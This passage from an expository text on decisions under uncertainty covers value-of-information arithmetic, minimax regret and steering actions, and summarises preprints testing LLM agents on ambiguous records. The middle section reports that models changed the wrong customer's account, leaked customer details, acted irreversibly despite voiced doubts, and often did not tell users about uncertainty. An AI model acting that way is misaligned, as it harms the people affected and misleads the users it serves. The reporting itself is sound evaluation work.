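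More generally, a check is worth Tr times the amount by which it reduces the probability of a wrong choice. If the check is right 80% of the time and the record provides no evidence, it cuts that probability from 50% to 20% and is also worth 90. If the agent gives one world a probability of 90%, a perfect check is worth 30, but a check that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing, like the single symptom question earlier.

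The formula assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but in the two-drug example they aren't. Testing for type in the uniform world loses 5 cures per hundred patients, while skipping the test in the split world loses 25. At even odds, a doctor who can't find out which world she is in should test everyone, with an expected loss of 2.5 cures per hundred. For a thousand patients, she should therefore give up at most 25 cures to learn the answer, whereas the formula gives 125 if the loss is set at 25 per hundred. A late answer is worth less, since one that arrives after half the patients have been treated can prevent only half the loss.

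Huang also assumes in this calculation that the agent already knows what to do in each world. If an audit might show that the current policy is wrong without showing which policy is right, the agent also has to account for the resources needed to find a better one.

### Asking someone who knows

Sometimes the easiest way to get new evidence is to ask the person who made the request. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an unreviewed preprint about AI assistants that act on people's records. A user might ask an assistant to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two passengers have that name. If the search tool returns only the first match, the assistant sees the same result whether one reservation exists or two.

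In that case, by the argument behind the two-world bound, an assistant acts without asking equally often whether there is one record or two. Telling it to be careful can make it act less often, but by the same amount in both cases.

Zhao and colleagues tested 36 earlier models on 16 such requests and ran some of the tests on three newer ones, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. None of the actions could be undone. The percentages show how often the models went ahead:

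| Records | What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | First match only | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | First match and a note that others may match | 79%* | 3–14% |
| Two | One match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both matches | 20% | 0% |

*35 of the 36 models.

The newer models responded well to any clear sign of a second record, but they couldn't respond to one that the tool hid. The note's drawback is that it made them hold back almost as often when there was only one record. Telling the earlier models to ask in unclear cases cut their rate from 54% to 9% when the tool gave a count. When the tool returned only the first match, every model given that instruction still acted about equally often with one record and with two, as expected.

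To see what harm an agent could do when it can't tell two customers apart, researchers changed a widely used simulation of a shop's customer service. Its search tool returns the first customer with a given name and zip code, and the researchers added a second customer with the same details. When the tool returned the wrong customer, 13 earlier models changed that person's records or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations. The models completed about 10% of tasks, compared with 65% when only one customer had those details.

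Listing both customers reduced changes to the wrong account to about 5% of conversations, but the assistants often revealed one customer's details to the other. A tool that required a matching street address before returning an account avoided both problems. With a simulated user who knew the street, the assistants completed 66.5% of tasks, almost the same as with a single customer. The tool had a perfect safety record because of its design and because the user was truthful. Zhao and colleagues did not test users who lied or didn't know their street, and they warn that a real shop would also need to verify identity.

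A question separates the hypotheses only if the person's answer would depend on which one is true. Two of the newer models made 14 changes to the wrong account after telling the user they had doubts. Ten of those changes came after an answer that couldn't distinguish the two customers, and none came after one that did.

Asking also takes the user's time. Suppose one request in 200 has a hidden second match and the assistant would pick the wrong one half the time. Asking every time prevents one mistake in 400 requests, so it is worthwhile only if one mistake is at least as bad as asking 400 questions. Zhao and colleagues set a stricter standard that requires the assistant to look or ask however rare such matches are, unless it can undo the action and tells the user about the doubt in time. But when 13 earlier models could undo their actions, 12 went ahead in some cases where the tool had counted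 a second record, and 11 of those 12 told the user in at most half of these cases.

### Acting without an answer

If nobody can supply the answer, the agent may still have an action that works reasonably well in every remaining world. Suppose action a0 earns a reward of 1 in world W0 and nothing in W1, action a1 does the reverse, and a safe action earns 0.7 in both. Choosing between a0 and a1 by coin toss earns an average of only 0.5 in either world. The agent should prefer the safe action unless it thinks one of the worlds is more than 70% likely.

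An agent with no basis for such probabilities needs another rule. *Maximin* picks the action whose worst payoff is highest. *Minimax regret* picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. Here both choose the safe action, which has a worst payoff of 0.7 and a regret of 0.3 in either world.

They disagree about testing for patient type:

| | Cures per hundred, uniform world | Cures per hundred, split world | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
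|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and match the drug | 55 | 85 | 55 | 5 |
| Skip the test | 60 | 60 | 60 | 25 |

A doctor following maximin skips the test, because her worst case is 60 cures without it and 55 with it. She would skip it even if testing cured every patient in the split world, because maximin depends only on the worst case for each action. A doctor following minimax regret tests, because she then risks losing 5 cures instead of 25. A doctor willing to use probabilities would test if she thought the split world had a probability above one sixth.

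The econometrician Charles Manski has applied minimax regret to treatment decisions in which the evidence confines a treatment's effect to a range without settling whether it is better or worse than the alternative. He calls this *partial identification*. If the new treatment might gain as much as G or lose as much as L compared with the old one, giving it to a share q of patients has a largest regret of either (1 − q)G or qL. The larger of the two is smallest when

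q = G/(G + L)

With G = 25 and L = 5, the doctor should test five sixths of her patients, which limits her regret to about 4.2 cures per hundred. Treating similar patients differently also produces evidence if she can observe the results. In this example, she would soon find out which hypothesis was true and could then treat everyone alike. If the results arrive too late or never, dividing the patients only limits her regret.

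One objection to minimax regret is that adding an option the agent wouldn't choose can change its choice among the others. Suppose a third policy would cure 90 patients per hundred in the uniform world and 20 in the split world. The regret from testing in the uniform world then rises from 5 to 35, while the largest regret from skipping the test is 30. A doctor who has to treat everyone the same way would therefore switch from testing to skipping the test, even though she wouldn't adopt the third policy. Maximin doesn't have this problem, but it compares actions only by their worst outcomes and ignores what they could gain otherwise.

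### Steering toward a shared good action

When no action is good enough under every hypothesis, the agent may be able to change its situation so that one is. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (Guo and Wang, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, describes an imagined rescue robot in a mine with 14% of its battery left. Its sensors suggest either a gas leak or smoke from a fire, which need different responses. The robot could use 6% of its battery to either run a chemical analysis or open the ventilation doors. Ventilation clears the air in both cases, so the robot can then leave by the main shaft without knowing which hazard it faced.

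Guo and Wang call the two approaches distinguishing and homogenizing. When each action has a known cost, the agent can compare them by working backward. The battery it needs is the smaller of two amounts:

- the cost of the cheapest plan that works under every remaining hypothesis, if there is one
- the smallest total, over the possible next actions, of the action's cost and the most that it might need afterward

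Suppose dealing with a gas leak takes 5% of the battery, dealing with a fire takes 10%, and leaving after ventilation takes 7%. Analysis followed by dealing with a fire could take 6 + 10 = 16%, while ventilating and then leaving takes 6 + 7 = 13%. With 14% left, only ventilation guarantees success.

Their main theorem shows how steering reduces the evidence an agent needs. Let δ be the highest acceptable probability of failure, which must be below one half. For two hypotheses, let g be the probability, if the first is true, that the agent stops in a situation where both accept the same plan. The average evidence it gathers against the second hypothesis, measured by KL divergence, must then be at least

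kl(1 − δ − g, δ), where kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

The requirement falls to zero once g reaches 1 − 2δ. The agent may stop where the hypotheses still need different plans and choose one that suits the first. The probability of this is at least 1 − δ − g if the first hypothesis is true, and at most δ if the second is. When g is below 1 − 2δ, these two probabilities must differ, which is possible only if the agent's observations distinguish the hypotheses to some extent.

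For a 10% failure limit, the agent needs at least 1.76 units of evidence if it never reaches a shared situation, 0.51 if it reaches one 40% of the time, and none if it reaches one 80% of the time. In the earlier example of a drug that cures either 60% or 30% of patients, each patient provides about 0.19 units, so the agent needs to test an average of at least nine, three and zero patients, respectively. The theorem gives only a minimum, so an agent that meets it may still fail.

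Guo and Wang tested a planning program on two simulated problems, repairing a computer network with an unknown fault and guiding a damaged robot through a grid. The program looks a limited number of steps ahead, rejects any plan with an estimated failure rate above 10% under some plausible fault, and picks the remaining plan with the best worst-case success. It scored 0.007 to 0.35 higher than the other methods that stayed within the failure limit, on a measure based on success under the worst fault. Some other methods succeeded more often but exceeded the limit. When sudden losses of resources were possible, methods that kept testing until they had identified which action to take failed in 25% to 40% of cases under the worst fault, because they used up the resources they needed for recovery.

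To check where the improvement came from, Guo and Wang replaced the steering actions with others that cost the same but left the faults needing different plans. The score fell by 0.12 to 0.34, exactly as much as when they removed the steering actions. So the improvement didn't come from having more actions to choose from. But they designed both problems to include actions like the ventilation doors, so the results don't show how often a real agent would have such an action. The program also needs estimates of each action's outcome under each fault, and an agent facing an unfamiliar failure may not have them.
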